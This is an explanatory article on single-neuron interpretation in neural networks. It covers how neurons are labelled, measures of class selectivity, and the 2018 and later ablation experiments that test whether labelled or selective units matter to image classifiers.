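# Single-neuron interpretations that failed to generalize or matter

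## How a neuron gets a label, and three ways the label can be wrong

Single-neuron interpretation is a way of explaining an artificial neural network one neuron at a time. A researcher picks a neuron, finds out which inputs make its value high, and gives it a label such as "lamps" or "dog fur". The practice developed in research on image networks from about 2009. It later spread to networks that process text, where a neuron whose value followed the sentiment of product reviews became well known in 2017. Experiments since 2018 have tested such labels, often with disappointing results. How much those results count against explaining networks by single neurons depends on what a researcher wanted the label to explain.

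### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer's numbers. A neuron (or unit) is one number in such a set, and its activation is its value for a given input. To compute an activation, the network typically multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Nobody chooses what a neuron in the middle of the network should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

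Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so each unit produces a grid of values called a feature map. In the network that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the first layer has 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values, and the last pooling layer has 256 maps of 6 by 6. The next two layers each have 4,096 units that produce a single value. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues count an entire feature map as one unit, which is reasonable because one set of weights produces all of it.

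Researchers use the word "neuron" more loosely for language models. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single dimension of any component's output. By that definition, the smaller version of BERT, a language model from Google, has 768 neurons at the output of each layer block and 64 at the output of each attention head, although the network computes the two kinds in quite different ways.

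A direction assigns a weight to every neuron in a layer. The activation along it is the sum of the neurons' activations, each times its weight (the dot product). Suppose three neurons have activations 2, 5 and 1. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) then has activation 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. The direction (0, 1, 0) is just the second neuron, so its activation is 5. A neuron is therefore one direction among infinitely many, and only experiments can determine whether it deserves more attention than the others.

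### Why researchers looked at single neurons

The habit of interpreting neurons one at a time comes partly from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from one brain cell at a time while showing patterns of light to cats, and found cells that respond to an edge at a particular place. Later work described cells further along the visual pathway that respond to increasingly complex patterns. In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin made fun of where this seemed to lead. As Barwich recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), he told students at MIT about a fictional surgeon who cut out the cells for a patient's mother and then moved on to "grandmother cells", a term that researchers later adopted. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) also attributes the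 habit to the available equipment, which for a long time made it hard to record many cells at once.

Later recordings from humans gave the idea some support, but also suggested that a neuron's label could mislead. One cell in a patient's brain responded to many pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and became known by her name. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the same cell did not respond when she was pictured with Brad Pitt, but responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston.

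The encouraging result in artificial networks came from Zhou and colleagues, whose network learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any labels for objects. They still found units in its last pooling layer that detected objects, including 15 for buildings, 9 for people, and 6 that each detected a different kind of lamp. This makes sense, since a bed is good evidence of a bedroom. But 115 of the layer's 256 units detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues left open what those units did.

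### How researchers find a label

Zhou and colleagues labeled units using top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset that activate a unit most. They showed online workers each unit's top 60 images and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that covered more than three quarters of their images. To find out which part of an image mattered, the team covered an 11-by-11-pixel patch in about 5,000 different positions and recorded how much the activation changed each time.

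That last step addressed a problem that Erhan, Bengio and colleagues had raised in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), which is that a whole image does not show which of its parts excites the unit. They had also asked how many examples to keep and how to combine them, and these questions still have no obvious answer. The 60 images that excite a unit most are a small fraction of a large dataset, and someone who looks only at them cannot tell whether the unit is also moderately active on thousands of others.

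Erhan and colleagues proposed synthesizing the input instead. Their procedure starts from random pixels and computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation. It then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, rescales their values to a fixed overall magnitude, and repeats these steps until the activation stops rising. Nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern, which suggested that a unit responds most strongly to one particular input. But their networks were small and had been trained only on handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural images. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports a unit in a larger network for which the procedure kept producing a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

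*Feature Visualization* (2017) points out that synthesis, unlike reading examples, can separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear in the same photographs. But without extra constraints the result is mostly high-frequency noise, and even a clean result shows only a single extreme case. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the synthesized picture contained eyes and downward curves, so one might have labelled it "tops of dogs' heads". When the researchers generated several pictures and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, and "fur texture" looked like the better label. Real images broadly confirmed this, though one of them was a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. No short label fits such mixed units, which researchers call polysemantic.

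In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled units by a measurement instead of having a person interpret them. They collected images annotated, most of them pixel by pixel, with objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, and tested each unit against 1,197 of these concepts. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds only 0.5% of the time across all images and positions. They then enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marked every pixel above the threshold. The score for a concept is the number of pixels marked by both the unit and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either, over the whole dataset (intersection over union). A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

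This cut-off is low, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each meet it if they share 77. But the 0.5% rule limits scores for common concepts. If a concept fills 10% of all pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels can score at most about 0.05, even when every pixel it marks is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Human raters also judged the labels. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. One cause is that the method can only choose labels from a list of concepts. For one unit, the annotators wrote "windows", but the best match on the list was the texture "chequered".

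Network Dissection also gave some reason to prefer neurons to other directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had found that the top images for randomly chosen directions were as coherent as those for single units. If that is right, a neat label is no sign that the neuron has a special role in the network. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotation, replacing the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. No information was lost, because a later layer could undo the mixing, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. Network Dissection used a stricter test than the 2013 paper, which probably explains part of their disagreement. It is harder to match the outline of an annotated object than to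 see some theme in a row of pictures.

### Class selectivity

For a classifier, i.e. a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, there is a cruder measure that needs no annotated pixels. Morcos and colleagues adapted it from neuroscience. They compute a unit's average activation on each class in the test set (for a feature map they first average over all positions), take the highest of these class means, and compare it with the mean over all the other classes:

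selectivity = (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean over the other classes)

A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. It would score 1 if it were active only on dogs, and 0 if its average were the same for every class. The index ignores scale, so averages of 0.9 and 0.1 also give 0.8, even though the unit's signal is ten times weaker.

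A unit with a low score can still be useful. For example, a unit might average 1.0 on one class, 1.1 on the next, and so on up to 1.9 on the tenth. The highest mean is 1.9 and the other nine average 1.4, so the index is 0.5 / 3.3, or about 0.15. But the unit carries a little information about every class, and a later layer can combine it with similar information from other units. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The index also measures selectivity only for the listed classes. A unit that averages 9 on three furry animals out of ten classes, and 1 on the rest, scores about 0.53, even if "fur" describes it perfectly.

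### Description, transfer and dependence

Suppose, then, that a researcher has labelled a unit "dog fur". There are at least three separate things to doubt.

The label may misdescribe what activates the neuron, even on the images it came from. Checking this means looking beyond the top examples for dog fur that doesn't activate the neuron and for other things that do, such as the spoon. It is partly a matter of judgement how serious the exceptions are. The label "fur-like texture" would cover the spoon, but a vague enough label would cover almost anything.

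A label can also fit one dataset and fail on the next. Top-activating examples come only from the data the researcher searched, so if those data contain dogs but no carpets, nobody will discover that the unit also responds to carpets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron for which either of two text collections alone would have supported a confident label, but its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in one collection and statements that began with a date in the other.

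The network also may not depend on the neuron at all. A label records a correlation between inputs and an activation, but later layers may ignore that activation or receive the same information from other units. Sajjad and colleagues note in their survey that methods that match neurons to concepts do not by themselves show how much the neurons matter to the model's performance.

Researchers usually test whether a network depends on a neuron by ablating it. They fix the neuron's activation at a constant, run the network again on the same test data, and compare its accuracy or loss (the error score that training minimizes) with the original. In a convolutional network, they fix the whole feature map at once. The constant is usually zero, but the choice affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units in image classifiers at their average activation did more damage than setting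 them to zero, though one would expect it to do less if the average were the more neutral value. They used zero in all their ablation experiments.

Removing the "dog fur" unit might lower a network's accuracy by two percentage points, but it would do the same if the unit were labeled "carpets", so the drop cannot show that either label is right or that it would hold on other images. Nor does a drop of zero show that the label is wrong, since the unit may respond only to dog fur while other units supply the same information. This redundancy also means that ablating neurons one at a time only partly reveals what the network depends on. If two units are copies of each other, the network may lose no accuracy when either is removed but fail when both are. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding such groups would require ablating every possible combination of neurons, which is infeasible for any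 sizable network, and that the shortcuts researchers use instead can miss some groups.

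## The 2018 experiments that removed class-selective neurons from image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind ablated units in three image classifiers to test whether the units that respond most clearly to one class are also the ones a network needs. According to them, nobody had checked this before, although engineers had long deleted units to make trained networks smaller and other researchers had published examples of units with striking labels.

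The simplest network was a perceptron, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. It classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network with 64 to 512 feature maps per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The largest was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The researchers counted ResNet-50's answer as correct if the right class was among its top five predictions.

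### Networks that memorize break sooner

A large network can memorize its training images and still fail on new ones. To produce such networks, Morcos and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, so that many pictures of cats were labeled as trucks or frogs. A network can fit those labels only by memorizing them. The researchers expected memorization to use more of the network's capacity than learning patterns shared by many images. If so, a network that memorizes is more likely to be using any given unit, and removing a unit at random is more likely to reduce its accuracy.

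The researchers tested the networks by cumulative ablation. They set units to zero one at a time in random order, kept them at zero, and measured accuracy after each step until no units were left. Accuracy started near 100% and fell to the level of guessing. They used ten random orders per network and measured accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on shuffled labels has nothing to generalize. They removed units from every layer of the perceptron, but only from the last three layers of each of the two convolutional networks.

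In all three designs, accuracy fell sooner in the networks trained on shuffled labels, although more shuffling did not always mean an earlier fall. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the team also added random noise to all units at once, scaled to how much each unit normally varies, and the networks trained on shuffled labels again lost more accuracy. This noise pushes the activations along random directions, so these networks are not fragile only to changes in individual neurons.

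Shuffled labels are artificial, and the team then trained 200 networks of identical design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across all 200, networks that generalized better tended to have a larger area under the ablation curve, meaning they lost accuracy more slowly as neurons were removed. The researchers had varied the learning rate to get a spread of good and bad networks, so it could explain part of this relation.

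The relation was strong enough to help choose training settings. In a further set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 different training settings, the Spearman correlation between the area and accuracy on new images was 0.914. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When the team drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, they got the best setting 13% of the time and one of the best five 83% of the time. Picking at random would have given 2% and 10%. The team cautioned that all these results came from simple datasets.

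Dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of the units at each step, gave only limited protection against the removal of units. MNIST networks trained with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network can copy its information to just enough units to survive dropout, and that dropout doesn't encourage further copies.

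Later work confirms that memorization is fragile, but complicates the idea of a "memorizing network", because the same network can be fragile on the images it has memorized and robust on the rest. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images and searched, for each image, for the fewest units whose removal would change the network's answer. Removing about five units was often enough for a mislabelled image, roughly a third of the number needed for a correctly labelled one. These units were scattered over many layers.

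Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that individual neurons mixed memorization with generalization. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The networks reproduced the wrong answers, but when the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the networks solved new sums almost perfectly. Dividing the neurons into a memorizing group and a generalizing group helped much less, because the addition rule was spread across the neurons.

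For anyone who interprets neurons, the main lesson of the cumulative experiments is that the classifiers that work best are also the least affected by losing a few units, whatever those units are labeled. But these experiments removed units in bulk, so they don't show which units matter. Morcos and colleagues addressed that question separately.

### Selectivity and damage

The researchers took networks trained on correct labels and removed one unit at a time. They measured how much each removal increased the loss on test images, and compared that increase with the unit's class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the others.

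On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095. Removing more selective units tended to hurt more, but one ranking accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Those maps could still have helped the network, but typically less than the less selective ones did. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

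These comparisons pool units from different layers, which can produce a misleading correlation. Selectivity rose with depth in the two convolutional networks, and ablation did more damage in early layers than in late ones in all three networks. Pooling would therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage even if the two were unrelated within each layer. Morcos and colleagues checked for this by computing the relation for each layer separately. Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation.

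In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) thought that pooling units from different layers explained more of the DeepMind team's result. They trained perceptrons on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, ranked the units by several measures, and removed them cumulatively from the top or bottom of each ranking. Across whole networks, they got much the same result as the DeepMind team. In MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the units with the least information about the class did far more damage than removing units at random. Nearly all of those units were in the first layer, which supplies general features that the second layer combines. But within single layers of networks that used ReLU, the usual activation rule, which sets negative values to zero, removing the most selective or most informative units generally did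 the most damage.

Amjad and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the negative relation on CIFAR-10 remained within the early layers. The 2018 experiments also removed single feature maps from convolutional networks, while Amjad and colleagues removed ranked groups of units from perceptrons and used a different measure of selectivity. The 2018 networks used batch normalization, a training technique discussed below, and Amjad and colleagues got no clear results for networks trained with it. How well selectivity predicts importance seems to depend on the network and on how many units researchers remove at once.

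### Two checks on the result

Morcos and colleagues also tried mutual information in place of the selectivity index. It was also generally a poor predictor of how much damage removing a neuron would do, although the two seemed somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

The researchers also compared each feature map's selectivity with its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its filter weights. In research on shrinking networks, the L1 norm had predicted fairly well how much damage removing a feature map would do, so if selectivity were a good predictor too, one would expect the two to rise together. On ImageNet they were unrelated, and on CIFAR-10 the more selective feature maps tended to have smaller weights. The researchers stress that some units do matter more than others, and that it may well be possible to predict which, but not from selectivity.

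This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because two unrelated measures can both predict damage moderately well, for example if each has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The weight norm is also only a proxy for importance. Later in 2018, Barrett and colleagues described it as one of the best signals of a feature map's importance, but *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still treats the link between large weights and importance as something to test, though for individual weights.

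### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each unit's values during training, using their average and spread over the current batch of images. It makes training easier and often improves accuracy on new images. Morcos and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without it. The networks trained with it were much more robust to cumulative ablation, and their feature maps had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information.

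These two results are compatible because a feature map that helps a little with all ten classes can have a low selectivity index and still be informative. Batch normalization therefore seems to have spread information about each class over more feature maps, which would also explain why removing some of them did less damage.

Amjad and colleagues also found that batch normalization made networks more robust to random ablation, but selectivity was higher in their perceptrons, so greater robustness does not always come with lower selectivity. They had combined batch normalization with dropout, and their measure, unlike the index, is also high for a unit that separates a group of classes from the rest. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

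### What replaces the missing unit

Morcos and colleagues set removed units to zero because, in their CIFAR-10 networks, this hurt performance less than setting them to their average activation. They note that performance is likely to suffer badly if the replacement is a value the unit rarely takes. This probably explains the difference, since a ReLU unit is often exactly zero and later layers were often given that value during training. The average may fall in a rarely used range between zero and the unit's strong activations.

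The finding does not hold in general. Amjad and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero did less damage in some networks, while replacing them with their average did less in others, depending on the layer, the training method and the order of removal. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) explain why the choice of replacement matters. Replacing an activation deletes information that later layers need, but it can also give them false information, for instance by making one input look like another. Only the effect of the lost information shows how much the network needs the component. To isolate that effect as far as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage.

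They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which had to complete sentences with the right person's name. They replaced whole components of the model, each much larger than a neuron. For the median component, the least possible damage was 11% of the damage from zeroing and 33% of the damage from using the average. Zero therefore exaggerated importance more than the average did, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero for its main experiments, though it calls the value arbitrary and repeats the experiments with averages as a check.

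Zeroing also affects selective and unselective units differently. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network is active only on cats. It is already at zero for the other nine classes, so zeroing it changes nothing for 90% of the test images. Even if the network can no longer recognize any cats, its accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points. With a thousand equally common classes, as in ImageNet, the limit is a tenth of a point. A unit that is active on every class has no such limit. The loss that Morcos and colleagues measured has no fixed maximum, but averaging it over all test images also dilutes the damage to a single class.

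Researchers who looked at classes separately did find that removing selective neurons lowered accuracy on particular classes, beginning with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). In a recent example from sound recognition, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) describes zeroing 22 of a network's roughly 37,000 neurons, chosen because they responded to both angry and happy speech. Accuracy fell on those two emotions and changed little on the others, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

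### Selective, interpretable and important

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, and they say their results may not apply to selectivity for features such as edges or textures. This is a large gap because many of the best-known labels are for features, and a unit that detects dog fur, for example, may have only a moderate class-selectivity index. There is some evidence that selectivity for features behaves differently. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita found in 2018 that removing units with a strong preference for edges at a particular angle reduced accuracy more than removing units with a weak preference.

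A high index does not guarantee a clear label either, because a unit can have one and still respond to many images outside its class. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had an index above 0.9. A unit in another layer scored 0.92 for monarch butterflies, which means its average activation was about 24 times as high on monarchs as on other images. But the other images outnumbered the monarchs by about 580 to 1, and more than 99% of the images above the activation threshold that best separated the two groups showed something else. Of the 1,241 monarchs, 72 did not activate the unit at all. AlexNet was not one of the networks in the 2018 experiments, whose selective units may have been better detectors. The imbalance is also far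 smaller in datasets with only ten classes.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), DeepMind's public account of the work, said that "cat neurons" were no more important than "confusing" ones. It illustrated the contrast with one neuron that was active only for cats and another that responded to a jumble of unrelated pictures. This treats "interpretable" as a synonym for "class-selective". By that standard, the dog-fur unit would be closer to the confusing neurons, even though its label is clear.

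The data show only that, in these classifiers, the strength of a unit's preference for one class was a poor guide to how much the overall loss would rise without it. The paper also makes two hedged suggestions that go beyond this. One is that highly selective units may harm a network. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 does not establish this, because a unit can be less useful than others without being harmful. The batch normalization result is suggestive, but batch normalization changes much else about how a network trains. *Selectivity considered harmful* points out that ablating units in a trained network cannot show whether they needed to become selective in the first place, and that testing this requires changing selectivity during training.

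The paper also suggests that methods which focus on highly selective units, or which synthesize the ideal input for a unit, may mislead. The ablation experiments count against inferring that a unit is a key part of how the network works because it has a clear label, though they do not show that such methods are wrong about what excites a unit. A researcher who keeps only the units with tidy labels therefore has no reason to think that those units matter most to how the network works.

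## What average accuracy hides when one neuron is removed

Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba responded to the DeepMind experiments in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Zhou and Bau had worked on Network Dissection and had reason to defend single units. They confirmed that removing a class-selective unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, but objected to relying on the average because it can hide large losses in individual classes.

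### The bed unit

The main example is unit 115 in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The image regions that activate it most strongly show beds. Setting the unit's weights to zero, so that it contributed nothing, lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

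Every class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points, and the drop in the bedroom class lowers it by another 0.04. Together the two classes account for about half of the overall drop, and the rest is the net result of smaller losses and gains in other classes.

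Other units gave similar results. Removing one that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except lettering on a pale surface.

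In the three convolutional layers the researchers plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But for more than half of the 256 units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Most removals also slightly improved accuracy on a few classes, and the researchers could not explain this by what the unit responded to.

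The team also removed several units for the same class, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt that class most. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Since the average class started at about 50%, removing ten of the 256 units destroyed most of the network's ability to recognize a given scene. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

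### Selectivity and the worst-hit class

The team found that removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10. But for the class that each unit's removal hurt most, more selective units did more damage. Units that matched a visual concept well also tended to do more damage to their worst-hit class, though this relation was weaker. The researchers took the weaker relation to mean that these units spread their contribution over many classes.

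The plots show a drop in accuracy as a negative change. Removing a more selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less, so selectivity correlates positively with the overall change. It also tends to reduce accuracy more for the worst-affected class, so selectivity correlates negatively with the worst class change. Morcos and colleagues measured the increase in the network's loss instead, so their negative correlation on CIFAR-10 agrees with the positive one here that removing more selective units tends to do less overall damage.

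The result for the worst-hit class is weaker evidence for the importance of selective units than it may seem. An overall drop of 0.2 points amounts to 73 points summed across the 365 classes. Spread evenly, the damage would lower each class's accuracy by 0.2 points, but concentrated in four classes, it would lower each of those by about 18. The worst-class loss therefore rises as damage becomes more concentrated, even if the total stays the same. Removing a unit that is nearly inactive on most classes can do little damage to those classes, so one would expect selective units to score high on this measure whether or not they matter more in total. The result does show that many units whose removal looks harmless on average are important to at least one class.

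### Could chance produce such drops?

Anyone who looks for the largest loss among 365 changes in class accuracy will find one, even if removing the unit only makes some borderline answers wrong and others right. The expected size of that loss depends on the number of test images. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports 200 per class for scenes and 50 per class for ImageNet.

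Suppose removing a unit changes the outcome for 10% of the images in every class, and each change is equally likely to make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. In a class of 200 images, about 20 outcomes change. The net change in correct answers averages zero, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 images (2.2 percentage points). Across 365 classes, the largest loss will typically be about three standard deviations, or between 6 and 7 points. In an ImageNet class of 50 images, the standard deviation is √5 images, or 4.5 points, and the largest loss across 1,000 classes will typically be around 14 points.

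Chance therefore cannot explain the 23-point drop for youth hostels, which is about ten standard deviations, let alone the drop for waterfalls. The figure for half of the conv5 units is less certain. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that shares three authors with the 2018 reply, reports 100 validation images per scene class. With 100 images, the typical maximum drop from chance alone rises to about 9 points, and it would be higher if removing a unit changed more than 10% of the outcomes. For some of the units whose removal lowered a class's accuracy by just over 10 points, chance may account for much of the drop.

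The 2018 team ran one experiment that partly controls for luck. They rotated a layer into random mixtures of its units, as in Network Dissection, and set one mixture at a time to zero. Luck should inflate the worst-class losses for these random directions too, because the images and the number of classes are the same. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, removing single units still caused larger worst-class losses than removing random directions. The control is only partial because removing a random direction may change fewer answers, in which case luck would inflate its worst-class loss less. Removing units also lowered overall accuracy more than removing random directions did, but the difference was tiny.

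A better safeguard is to choose the units on one set of images and measure the damage on another. Bau, Zhu and their co-authors did this in 2020 with VGG-16, a larger scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a class in the training images, then removed the top units and tested the network on held-out images. They scored each class as a two-way choice between that class and all the others, with both sides weighted equally, so random guessing gives 50%.

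For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the two-way score (ski resort or not) from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Overall accuracy across the 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The two-way score understates the damage because half of it depends on not mistaking other scenes for ski resorts. If the network almost never makes that mistake, it recognized about 63% of the ski resorts with all units intact, 28% without the top four and 7% without the top 20.

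Conversely, when the researchers removed the other 492 units and kept only the top 20, the ski-resort score was still 77.7%, although accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. They also removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, which left an average score of 53.0% for the class concerned. This result is much stronger evidence than the largest loss in a long list, although it concerns groups of 20 units rather than single ones.

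### Is the damaged class the one the unit prefers?

Removing the bed and waterfall units hurt accuracy on the classes their labels suggest. To test whether this held more generally, the 2018 team trained five AlexNets from different starting weights and tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when each conv5 unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on units from three of the networks and tested it on the 512 units from the other two. The classifier predicted the right class for 38.1% of units when given each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, and for 38.7% when given its match with each visual concept instead. That difference is three units, too few to show that either property is the better predictor.

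Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the properties do help predict which class will be damaged most. But the classifier was wrong for six units in ten. Some of those errors are near misses. Predicting "bedroom" for unit 115, a bed detector, would count as wrong because youth hostels lost more accuracy, even though the unit matters for both classes. The test also does not directly compare a unit's preferred class with its most damaged class, because the classifier was free to learn less obvious links between the two.

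Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that units' selectivity and activity together predict how much removing them harms recognition of a class better than selectivity alone. For a given class, they divided the units in each layer of four ImageNet classifiers into four bands by how much more active they were on that class than on others, then divided each band into four by average activation. They set each of the 16 groups to zero in turn and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the thousand classes.

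In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active lowered the correct class's rank the most. In one AlexNet layer, this lowered the rank by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases. For juncos, which are small birds, removing a group from any layer lowered it by at most 60 places. Removing many other selective groups had little effect, although a simple classifier using only their activations could still identify the class. The index that Morcos and colleagues used does not account for how strongly a unit activates, which may be one reason it predicted damage so poorly. In two of the networks, however, removing some less selective groups also did considerable damage. Because each group contained a sixteenth of a layer, these results are only weak evidence about any one unit.

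Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, also found that activation was a useful guide to the effects of removal. They took an AlexNet trained on images without class labels and added a final stage to sort its outputs into the ImageNet classes. They then used a separate set of pictures to find units throughout the network that responded most strongly to faces, and set all of them to zero. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the damage fell mostly on dog breeds and on objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles.

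Prince and colleagues chose the ten worst-hit classes using one set of images and measured the loss on another. Top-five accuracy in those classes fell by 53.2 points on average. Removing the units that preferred scenes left the same classes broadly unaffected. For units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or written words, the classes that activated a group most tended to lose the most accuracy when that group was removed. The correlation between activation and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57. Random groups of the same size showed no such relation.

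The class damaged by removing a unit is often one that uses the feature the unit detects, and it is not necessarily the class with the highest selectivity score. The 2020 study supports this reading, since units that ranked among the four most important for many classes also matched visual concepts more closely, while units important to only one class or none were harder to interpret. A snow detector is useful for recognizing ski resorts and any other snowy scene, so its class selectivity may be only moderate.

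### Units that cover for each other

Measuring accuracy on each class separately does not help if another unit can compensate for the missing one. Imagine two units, A and B, that both have activation 1 on bedrooms and 0 on everything else. A later unit adds the two activations and reports a bedroom if the sum is above 0.5. With both units in place, the sum for a bedroom is 2. If a researcher removes either unit alone, the sum is 1 and the network still recognizes every bedroom. The network recognizes none if the researcher removes both, because the sum is then 0.

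The result also depends on how the later layer uses the copies. If the later unit required a sum above 1.5, removing either A or B would stop the network from recognizing bedrooms, even though the remaining copy carried all the information. Doubling the weight on that copy would fix this. Amjad and colleagues use a similar example, two neurons with identical outputs, to show why both can score as important when measured one at a time, although the network needs only one.

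Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for units that can compensate for each other's removal, using a network small enough for units to be tested in pairs. The network classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The effect of removing a single unit from the first layer varied widely. Without unit 12, overall accuracy fell by 44.5 points, and the network lost most of its ability to recognize the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Without unit 19, it fell by 11.6 points, mostly because of the digit 1. Removing any one of four units made little difference. One of these was unit 6, whose removal lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Average accuracy hides much less with ten classes than with 365, because each class makes up a larger share of the average.

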